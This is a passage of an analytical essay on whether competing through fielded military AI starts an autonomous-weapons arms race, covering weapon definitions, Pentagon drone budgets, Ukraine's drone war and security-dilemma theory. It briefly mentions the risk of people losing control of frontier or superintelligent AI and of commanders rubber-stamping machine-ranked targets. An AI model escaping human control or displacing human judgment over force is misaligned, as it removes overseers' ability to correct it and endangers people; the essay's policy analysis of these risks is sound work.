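# Whether competing through fielded military AI starts an autonomous-weapons arms race

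## What does competing through fielded military AI mean, and why might it start a new race?

Fielded military artificial intelligence (AI) means systems that armed forces already use, as opposed to those in research or development. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations, maintain equipment and, in some weapons, find and attack targets. In its war on Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, reports that the military used AI tools in that war to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble packages of strikes.

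In a separate competition, companies in the United States and China are trying to build AI that matches human ability across the board, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then AI that exceeds it. Many researchers think this frontier race is dangerous, partly because people might lose control of what they build. Under the adoption strategy, governments would instead compete by spreading existing AI through the armed forces and the economy, and care less about building the most capable system first. Critics reply that armed forces will put AI into weapons as well as offices, that rivals will do the same, and that this could start a second dangerous race.

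### The adoption strategy

The best-known case for the strategy is *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), a Foreign Affairs essay by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on autonomous weapons policy in the Biden administration's Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University. The essay disputes an argument that they think had become too influential in Washington. According to that argument, the first AGI will improve itself, outpace every competitor and let its owner keep the others from catching up. Coming second would then be worth nothing, so a government should put everything into building AGI first.

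They answer that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as winning the race to build it. They also think that even a transformative invention brings its benefits through adoption, which takes decades and which the inventor cannot monopolise. Alessandro Volta made the first battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes did not get power outlets until many years later. Nicolaus Otto, a German, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford dominated the early car market because it had better production, not better engines. A country could therefore build the world's best models and still fall behind one that made better use of ordinary ones. They think China is closer to the right approach because it plans widespread adoption across industries by 2027.

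They recommend AI training for public employees, modern data systems, shared computing for university researchers and billions of dollars of procurement, especially for the Pentagon. The uses they name include logistics, predictive maintenance and acquisition paperwork, and they hardly mention weapons. Anyone who objects that the strategy starts a weapons race therefore has to show that military adoption will spread beyond these support tasks.

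In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre (2025) identify five AI races between the United States and China. One is the race to bring AI into national security, which covers intelligence work, faster decisions and "sophisticated autonomous systems". A 2026 White House memorandum directs the government to accelerate the use of AI in warfighting and intelligence.

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) compares the strategy with its rivals. Sprinters expect AGI soon and would put it ahead of other long-term security investments. Skeptics fear an investment bubble and would spend on ships and missiles instead. Marathoners expect AI to change one sector after another and care most about how well a country uses it. CNAS (2025) sides with the marathoners, arguing that the United States will not win the competition just by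 having models that beat Chinese ones on capability tests.

Horowitz and Kahn's description of the technology is the part of their case that has held up worst. In September 2025 they wrote that the most advanced language models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022, including shallow reasoning and brittle generalisation, and that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, looked like a normal advance. According to City Journal, some technology commentators had concluded by the last days of that year that AGI was already here, after updates to Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code let it finish complex programming tasks far more reliably and with much less supervision. Even if they were wrong, "shallow reasoning" no longer describes the strongest models of late 2026. This progress also weakens the premise that the competition will probably last a generation, though nothing has refuted it.

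The premise about adoption has held up better. In ChinaTalk's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz warns against equating a technical breakthrough with a government putting it to use. Faster progress in the laboratory doesn't close the gap between the two, and may widen it. Webster's version of the strategy also looks stronger than the original, because he recommended the marathon only "for now" and wanted Washington to stay ready for a sprint.

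### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. This follows the Pentagon's definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on these weapons, as quoted in Horowitz (2025), *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Horowitz points out that the policy does not require a human to be "in the loop", approving each attack, although officials often say it does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase the US government has deliberately left vague because the right level changes with the circumstances.

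The important word in the definition is "select". The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Three examples show how widely both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can vary.

A ship's close-in gun has the least discretion. The US Navy has had its Close-In Weapon System since the 1980s. It can detect an incoming threat and fire at it faster than any person could, without anyone approving the individual shot. But it defends only one ship, with the crew on board, against things flying towards it.

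The next example is a drone that homes in on its target after its radio link is cut. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that crashes into its target, could lose the connection and still pursue a target the pilot had already chosen. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, could do more on their own. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens. If the signal then dropped, each drone could adjust its path, use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact.

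*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that chose among targets. Ukrainian forces sent the drones into a field near Bakhmut in 2024, where they killed at least two soldiers. People chose the area, and AI identified the targets inside it. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the soldiers were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. Others think the Turkish Kargu-2 drone killed autonomously earlier, in Libya's civil war, but its manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously there.

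The official labels do not follow this order. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the ship's gun is autonomous because it selects its own targets, while the Switchblade is only semi-autonomous because a pilot selects its target. But most people would worry more about an armed drone that nobody can recall than about a gun on a ship. A yes-or-no label leaves out what kind of target the weapon may attack, over how large an area, for how long, and whether anyone can stop it.

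Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also change during flight. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander approved. Policy can also keep a weapon less autonomous than its technology allows. Anduril has advertised its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with a person only supervising, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack.

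Governments have had similar trouble with the wording. On 4 September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components, operating together, that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari (2026), in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the word "capable" is broad. In a network where any of several sensors might supply the target, each could count as part of the weapon merely because it is able to contribute. The mention of loss of life makes the characterisation narrower in that respect than the Pentagon's definition, which has no such condition.

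It seems best to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Kahn (2026) recommend asking how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. They think confusion on this point contributed to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic earlier in 2026.

They also separate three stages of a military decision. Leaders first decide to start an operation. Commanders and their staffs then work out what to attack. Last, operators use particular weapons against those targets. Autonomous weapons belong to the last stage, but much of the AI that armed forces have fielded, including the tools that helped rank targets in Iran, belongs to the middle one. Such decision support systems find, rank or recommend targets for people to decide on, and are not themselves weapons.

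The distinction is useful because a country can field a lot of military AI without fielding a single autonomous weapon. It is less reassuring about human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, approve, stop and answer for a weapon's use of force. A commander who approves a long list of machine-ranked targets without being able to check them makes the decision in name only. Horowitz takes this danger seriously in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, which places the real risk less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much.

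### Arms races and security dilemmas

An arms race is an abnormally fast military build-up by two or more rivals, each driven mainly by what the others do. Ordinary modernisation does not qualify, even when it is aimed at a particular rival, so scholars usually look for a surge in spending or forces.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, so the other responds. Both can end up worse off than when they began, even if neither wants a conflict.

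Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, denies that military AI meets the first description but thinks it fits the second. He illustrates the dilemma by citing Robert Work, who asked as US deputy secretary of defense what the United States should do if its competitors hand decisions to machines that decide faster, even if they decide badly. One state automates to gain speed, the next does so to keep up, and neither ends up with an advantage. Scharre also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who observes that making a rival less secure may deter an attack, and that the harm comes from how the rival responds.

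Scharre draws a historical parallel with poison gas. Fear of what France was developing helped to spur Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much militarily. If military AI had similar results, it would hardly matter that defence budgets had grown too slowly for the competition to be called an arms race. The objection to the adoption strategy can still hold if rivals react to each other and their reactions cause harm.

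### The substitution objection

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs:

1. When one country competes by fielding AI in its armed forces, its rivals field more military AI than they otherwise would.
2. That competition reduces human oversight of force, shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and spreads cheap autonomous weapons, in the end to armed groups as well as states.
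3. The strategy does not slow the frontier race enough to compensate for these harms.
4. So nothing is gained: the strategy replaces one dangerous race with another, or adds a second race to the first.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. The first is causal, and a rival's build-up does not establish it, because the rival might have built the same weapons anyway. The second covers three harms, some of which could occur without the others. For example, autonomous weapons might spread widely without making crises shorter. The third is a comparison that depends on how bad one thinks the frontier race is.

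The conclusion also assumes that the purpose of adopting military AI is to make the world safer. Horowitz and Kahn do not present adoption that way. They recommend it so that the United States does not fall behind, and their case about national advantage could hold even if the objection is entirely correct. The objection does count against the further claim that competing through adoption is the less dangerous course.

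Few writers defend all four steps together, but the first dates back to at least 2015, when prominent AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter on autonomous weapons. They described humanity's choice as whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one, and wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". This is a very strong form of premise 1, since it holds that a single country's decision is enough to start a race. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed another letter asking the United Nations for a ban.

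*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed version of the worry. It assumes that the weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, and its argument does not require superhuman AI. The paper argues that if a government loses machines instead of soldiers, starting a war does it less political damage. A strong state can then attack a weak one with less protest from its own public, and strong states can slide into small clashes with each other that may grow. More capable weapons make this worse because they let a government risk fewer soldiers.

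That harm is missing from premise 2, and it would remain even if engineers solved every reliability problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also fear an arms race and expect the weapons to spread widely. They would prefer to ban machines that make lethal decisions without direct human involvement, but in 2024 they thought the time for a full ban was running out. They proposed instead that armed forces never send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence alongside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) build on this work in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, adding the speed and unpredictability of AI systems as new routes to escalation. They conclude that arms control is necessary but that its present tools are not ready. *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, from the European policy institute ECDPM, covers all three harms in premise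 2.

Supporters of a ban or a binding treaty accept premise 2 and usually argue most forcefully about oversight. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's best example is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. It flew with no link to any person, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. International criminal law generally requires intent, and it is hard to say who intended those deaths because the operators had selected a category of target rather than a particular victim. Like the researchers who signed the 2015 letter, these supporters think governments can still prevent the race in premise 1, and they want governments to do so by treaty.

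Scharre accepts most of the conclusion but would not use the term "arms race." He agrees that competition could push people out of decisions, and adds that fear of falling behind may lead armed forces to field systems they have not properly tested.

The advocates of adoption mainly dispute premise 2. Horowitz and Kahn note that autonomy in weapons is decades old, and that a system running on board a weapon needs narrow, well-bounded software, which is easier to test than a general-purpose model. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), they do worry that armed forces are adopting AI under patchy rules or none, but they want states to respond by sharing good practice and building confidence in one another without giving up the technology. This is a reasonable answer to careless adoption but a weaker one to Scharre's problem, in which each government understands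 the risk and automates anyway because its rival has.

Other writers think both competitions are dangerous. Kahl and Mitre want the United States to win the race for military integration, but the last of their five races is a "race to the bottom" in which haste leads to unintended escalation, misuse by states or armed groups, or loss of control over a superintelligent system. They recommend narrow cooperation with China on safety while the competition continues. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further on the frontier race, and in *The AGI Entente Delusion* he rejects racing to AGI as contrary to America's own security interests. Someone who thinks both competitions are dangerous can accept the first two premises and still prefer the adoption strategy, if it sufficiently reduces the pressure to compete in the more dangerous race.

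People who write about weapons have discussed Premise 3 the least. Horowitz and Kahn regard the safety of frontier AI and the control of autonomous weapons as different problems, and would presumably resist trading one off against the other. But they concede in their 2025 essay that some of the best policies for adoption, such as support for research and for the power supply, will also bring more advanced systems sooner, which supports the objection.

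Whether the adoption strategy is safer also depends on how close AGI is. If AGI is far off, a government can comfortably decline to race for it, but slowing the frontier race then prevents less harm in the near term, so there is less benefit to weigh against the dangers of new weapons. If AGI is close, slowing that race could be very valuable, but few governments will believe they can risk losing it. The argument for the adoption strategy as the safer course therefore requires both that the frontier race is dangerous and that governments believe they can do without winning it.

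## Is there already an arms race in autonomous weapons?

Writers on military AI use "arms race" loosely, so answering the question requires a definition that can be tested against evidence. In a 1979 article, "Arms Races and Escalation", Michael Wallace defined an arms race as a period when the military spending of two or more countries grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their military rivalry, not because of unrelated domestic forces. He applied the term only to countries of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. By his figures, military spending had historically grown by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. Other scholars set different thresholds, and some set none.

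Paul Scharre used Wallace's test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* to argue that no AI arms race existed in 2021. He accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and interdependence, but thought spending on military AI did not meet the test. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of over $700 billion. Private companies were investing far more, but mostly not in weapons, so including their investment would have made "arms race" an even less accurate description.

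Scharre gave no growth rate for military AI, and spending that is a small share of the budget can still grow quickly. His argument still works if the measure is total military spending, as it was for Wallace. If the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research in a year, its whole budget would have grown by only 0.7%. But by that measure, almost no contest over a single new kind of weapon would count as an arms race, at least in its early years. Counting only spending on the new weapon would make almost any such contest an arms race, because spending that starts near zero nearly always grows by more than 10%. It therefore seems best to apply the test to both total military spending and spending on the new weapon.

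Scharre never denied that states were competing to adopt military AI. In June 2026, after the war with Iran, he wrote that the United States would not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons, because drones and AI were spreading to smaller states and armed groups (Scharre 2026). This claim is about who can get the technology, so it is compatible with his earlier denial of an arms race. But the budget figures he used to support that denial are now six years old.

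### The 240-fold increase

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The group had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) said the requested increase was apparently the largest in one year for any defence programme or office. David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, called the request the "largest single commitment to autonomous warfare in history", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*.

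The 2026 figure is the budget of one office, while the 2027 figure covers much of what the US armed forces do with drones. DAWG began in 2025 as a small team that tested drones and the software for controlling them. A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the 2027 request brings "all unmanned efforts" under coordinated oversight for the first time, including procurement, maintenance and training. The 2026 figure was also unusually low. For fiscal 2025 the Pentagon had requested $500 million for DAWG's predecessor, the Replicator Initiative, more than twice what DAWG received a year later.

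Not all of the money is for weapons, either. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of it: $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defending against drones, $13.5 billion for contested logistics (keeping forces supplied under attack), $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel. Counter-drone work and logistics together make up 52% of that total.

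It is fairer to compare against the previous year's requests across the whole department. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone work in fiscal 2026. For 2027, it requested $21 billion on top of the $53.6 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as drones that fly alongside fighter jets. The categories changed between the two years, so the growth rate depends on what one includes.

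| What the comparison covers | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG alone | $225.9 million (received) | $54.6 billion | about 240 times |
| Drones and autonomy, without counter-drone work or logistics | $13.4 billion (requested) | $25.7 billion | 1.9 times |
| Drones, autonomy and counter-drone work, without logistics | $16.5 billion (requested) | $40.1 billion | 2.4 times |
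| The same, plus the separate $21 billion | $16.5 billion (requested) | $61.1 billion | 3.7 times |

The last row probably overstates the growth, since some of the $21 billion is for munitions that would not have counted as drone spending in 2026. The second row may understate it, because the 2026 figure could include advanced aircraft that fall under the separate $21 billion in 2027. "Roughly a tripling" is a reasonable summary. Even the lowest figure is growth of about 90%, far above Wallace's 10% whether or not it is adjusted for inflation.

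But Wallace counted outlays, and the money requested for one year isn't all spent in that year. DAWG would have up to five years to commit the funds, with an option to do it in two. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion comes to $10.7 billion a year, which is less than the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems alone in 2026. Over two years, it comes to $26.8 billion a year. The Pentagon plans to spend more heavily at the start, so spending in the first years would be above the five-year average. The comparison is rough because the 2026 money won't all be spent within a year either, but it shows that the request could produce anything from a modest rise in yearly spending to a doubling or more.

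### What Congress has approved

As of 23 November 2026, Congress had not settled defence appropriations for fiscal 2027, so it had approved none of the $54.6 billion.

Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget, according to Defense One. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion in total through reconciliation. By July the House plan contained $73 billion for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies together, and Sivak and Touchberry (2026), in *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*, reported that defence hawks thought this far too little. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said on 18 November that the $350 billion was not going to happen, according to The Hill's *Top Republican says $350 billion defense reconciliation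 topline is ‘not gonna happen’* (2026). Five days later Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress was out of time to do reconciliation at all.

The size of the Pentagon's request is somewhat unclear. In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that it was requesting roughly $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, which would put the total above $100 billion. It is more likely the same money, because subtracting Defense One's figure of $1 billion for the regular budget from $54.6 billion leaves $53.6 billion.

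The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill would provide much less. The bill's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and an additional $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would get about $4 billion, or 7% of what the Pentagon wanted. Part of the disagreement is over the method of funding. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee objects to paying for lasting needs with one-off sums, and points out that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of the law's defence money.

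The $6.2 billion for drones is about 0.6% of the committee's bill, close to Scharre's 2021 figure of 0.7% for AI research. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the percentages cover different kinds of spending. Still, anyone who found his argument persuasive in 2021 has no reason to abandon it because of the committee's draft. The administration's request might be a reason, since $54.6 billion would be 3.6% of its proposed budget.

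The evidence is equally divided on Wallace's own measure, total military spending. The administration requested $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the current budget, which implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion. Growth of 42% would be extreme even compared with past arms races. But the House committee's bill is about $1 trillion (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*), the Senate committee's is $1.07 trillion, and Coons expects a final figure closer to $1 trillion. On any of these figures, the budget would barely grow, and it might shrink after inflation. The Senate committee says its bill puts defence spending at 3.22% of national output, well below the Cold War average.

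Total military spending could stay flat during a rapid shift towards autonomous weapons. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that if budget reconciliation failed, the department would give up some of its most sophisticated and expensive weapons for cheap autonomous ones. Wallace's measure would not register such a change, even if it altered how the United States fights.

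### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to have "service-like authorities" and both buy and use drones. The headline of Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, is slightly premature, because the command needs legislation and the Pentagon aims to establish it on 1 October 2027. Until then a team called Project Agincourt will test the arrangements, led by a senior enlisted Navy SEAL and the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies. Each of the armed services will also set up its own component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

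The plan for a four-star command is better evidence of lasting intent than a single year's budget request. The command would have its own career paths, so its officers' promotions would depend on autonomous systems, and they would argue for those systems in every later budget. Replicator had no permanent organizational home, which Defense One lists among the reasons it stalled.

Hegseth's stated reasons are relevant to the last part of Wallace's definition, which concerns the cause. He presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-assisted targeting, citing lessons from Ukraine. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, is setting up its own autonomous warfare command, and its spokesperson listed countering "narcoterrorism" first among its priorities. The Pentagon had introduced Replicator in 2023 as a counter to China. American officials therefore have several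 reasons for wanting drones, and some of those reasons would remain even if China had no drones.

### China, Russia and Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine involves the most drones. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment by a former US Army aviation officer, reports that each side makes millions of unmanned systems a year. Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands a month and uses about 9,000 a day. The US Army announced in December 2025 that it would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. At its present rate, Ukraine would use that many in about five and a half weeks.

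Most of these are first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Many carry some AI. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, found that AI navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and cut the number needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. At that price, both armies have an obvious reason to add more autonomy. But such a module usually guides a drone through the last stretch towards a target that a person has already chosen.

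Steckler says that every unmanned system in the war still needs at least one pilot. That is hard to reconcile with the swarm near Bakhmut that found its own targets after its operators had picked the area, unless launching a drone counts as piloting it. But it seems true of most of the drones. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting more, which it would hardly do if autonomous drones were about to replace them. Both sides have also moved somewhat away from autonomy by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam.

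The two countries' output has almost certainly grown much faster than 10% a year since 2022. Whether that counts as an arms race depends partly on the definition. Wallace wanted to distinguish arms races from build-ups with other causes, and countries at war build weapons quickly because they are using them up. The war is better evidence of how fast a country can expand production under pressure than of an arms race between countries at peace.

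The evidence about China concerns its manufacturing capacity more than its military. Chinese companies supply 90% of the American commercial drone market and over 80% of the world's. China also provides batteries and rare earth minerals that American drone makers need, and is on course to dominate in the simpler chips that drones use in large numbers. It could probably build far more small drones than the United States if it chose to. But its share of the civilian market does not show how many armed drones the Chinese military has bought, how many of those can select their own targets, or how quickly spending on them is rising. Wallace's definition requires growth on the Chinese side, however large the American increase, and this evidence does not establish it.

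### From budgets to weapons in service

Even after Congress approves money for autonomous weapons, turning that money into weapons is slow. Steckler groups the obstacles in the US military into eight categories: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

The technical problems matter most for the cheap drones that the Pentagon wants in large numbers. A small drone can carry only a light battery and a modest processor. The best object-detection models that run on such hardware perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and models that can reason about a scene take too long for combat. Enemies also try to fool the models. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Larger aircraft have room for better sensors and computers, and Steckler thinks capable autonomy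 is close for them. He expects many cheap drones with operators and far fewer large autonomous ones.

Manufacturing is a second constraint that money cannot quickly remove. One manufacturer told reporters that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", because the government restricts Chinese components in weapons. American labour also costs more. A Ukrainian drone company pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

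Replicator shows how bureaucracy can hinder an autonomous-weapons program. It launched in 2023 to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Replicator drew on the armed services' existing budgets, so the services insisted on their usual contracts and a committee of their officers picked the drones. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. DAWG is meant to correct some of these problems, with its own funding and more emphasis on software that can run on any cheap drone.

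Politics also causes delays. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire its Global Hawk drone and spend the money on something that could survive electronic attack, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it.

Culture is harder to measure, but it can keep an army from getting much use out of a large number of drones. Steckler gives an example from his own career. For about a decade, the Army paired Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army kept the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing.

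Proper testing also takes years. The Navy ordered an unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. The Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% in 2025, which may get weapons to units sooner but could also give soldiers more reason to distrust them. During the 2024 fighting with the Houthis, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat. Steckler classifies this case under integration because the Navy had given the crew neither the doctrine nor the training to trust the system.

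The last obstacle is that people have to approve attacks. Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Armed forces could remove much of this delay by changing their rules, so the need for approval is a weaker barrier than a shortage of factories. This doesn't show that competition will push them to change those rules.

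Steckler probably overstates how slow fielding has to be. Ukraine cut its approval time for new unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. The United States also moved quickly with LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that a very small company copied from Iran's Shahed. The company won a contract worth only $30 million in summer 2025, and the drone was used in combat less than a year later. Steckler accepts that a major war would lower most of the barriers to fielding, though he thinks it could not quickly supply missing components or retrain a whole force. He also wants to keep two of the barriers, testing and oversight, in a modernised form.

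LUCAS succeeded in rapid production, but cheap drones are not necessarily autonomous weapons. Much of the budget debate confuses the two. Hegseth has promised "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later, but a person can pilot a one-way attack drone until it hits. The first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, with over $1 billion in contracts at stake, went to a Ukrainian drone on a fibre-optic cable, which is there to keep a person in control.

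Among the AI systems that the US military already uses, software for finding targets has grown fastest. An intelligence official said that computer vision raised the number of targets the Pentagon's Maven system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. This fiftyfold increase was in a decision support system and cost far less than $54.6 billion, so a test based on spending would have missed it.

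### How the competition measures up

The United States and China meet the first two parts of Wallace's definition because they are roughly comparable in strength and each makes defence policy with the other in mind. Russia and Ukraine are less equal overall, but they are close in drone production, and their policies clearly affect each other.

The American request is two to four times the previous year's level, which easily meets the test of abnormal growth, but the congressional drafts provide far less than it asks for. The whole US defence budget meets the test only if one counts what the administration wanted. Private money is growing faster than public money. Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from $7 billion a year a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025, about 22% a year. That weakens Scharre's point that private AI investment has little to do with weapons, although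 this investment is not military spending and covers much more than autonomy. Wallace required both sides to be growing abnormally at once, and this evidence does not show China's growth rate.

The cause of the build-up is the least certain part of this question. Rivalry with China is one motive for the American build-up, along with lessons from other countries' wars, the need to protect bases from drones, and a wish to keep production lines open. Separating these motives requires evidence about what makes rivals react, which budget totals don't provide.

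By Wallace's definition, the United States and China are probably not yet in an arms race in autonomous weapons, but the case for that conclusion is weaker than it was in 2021, when Scharre could point out that the Pentagon spent little on AI and was not trying to spend much more. In 2026 the Pentagon is trying to spend much more, and the main obstacles are Congress and the difficulty of building the weapons. An appropriation near the $54.6 billion, together with a comparable rise in China, would satisfy the test on growth.

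## Would one country's decision to field more AI make its rivals field more?

The first premise of the substitution objection is causal, but nobody can observe how much military AI China and Russia would field if the United States fielded less. The case for the premise therefore rests on a theory of why states react to each other, and on signs in governments' statements and purchases that they do.

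### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the best-known version of the theory, contrasting states with householders. Someone who puts bars on the windows and avoids dark streets becomes safer without endangering anyone, but states have few measures like that. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, but any navy strong enough to do so could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did aim its navy at Britain, but the Germans also knew that Britain could use its fleet to threaten their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

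The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether current weapons make attacking or defending easier and cheaper. If defending is cheaper, a country can offset a rival's new weapons by adding fewer of its own. The rival then adds fewer still, and the build-up levels off. The dilemma is also less severe if governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

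Rivals mostly can't tell whether a country's military AI is meant for attack or defence. The same drone can stop a tank column or attack an airfield, and a software update that lets it find its own targets wouldn't show up in satellite photographs. The evidence on the offence-defence balance is mixed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out that cheap drones and constant surveillance have made massed tank attacks ruinous in Ukraine, which favours defenders. But cheap drones also reached airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. A shift towards offence would not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states did best when defence had a large advantage, but as the advantage moved to offence,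 their welfare fell and then partly recovered.

Even a government that expects its rival to respond may be right to arm. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* credits this point to Charles Glaser, who thinks competition is sometimes a state's best strategy and restraint or arms control is sometimes better. If falling behind would invite an attack, spending heavily just to keep even is better than saving the money. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 that reasoned this way about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built one, but would merely have wasted money if both did, because the railways would cancel out. The memo therefore favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither side would build, which Jervis thinks strongly biased the analysis.

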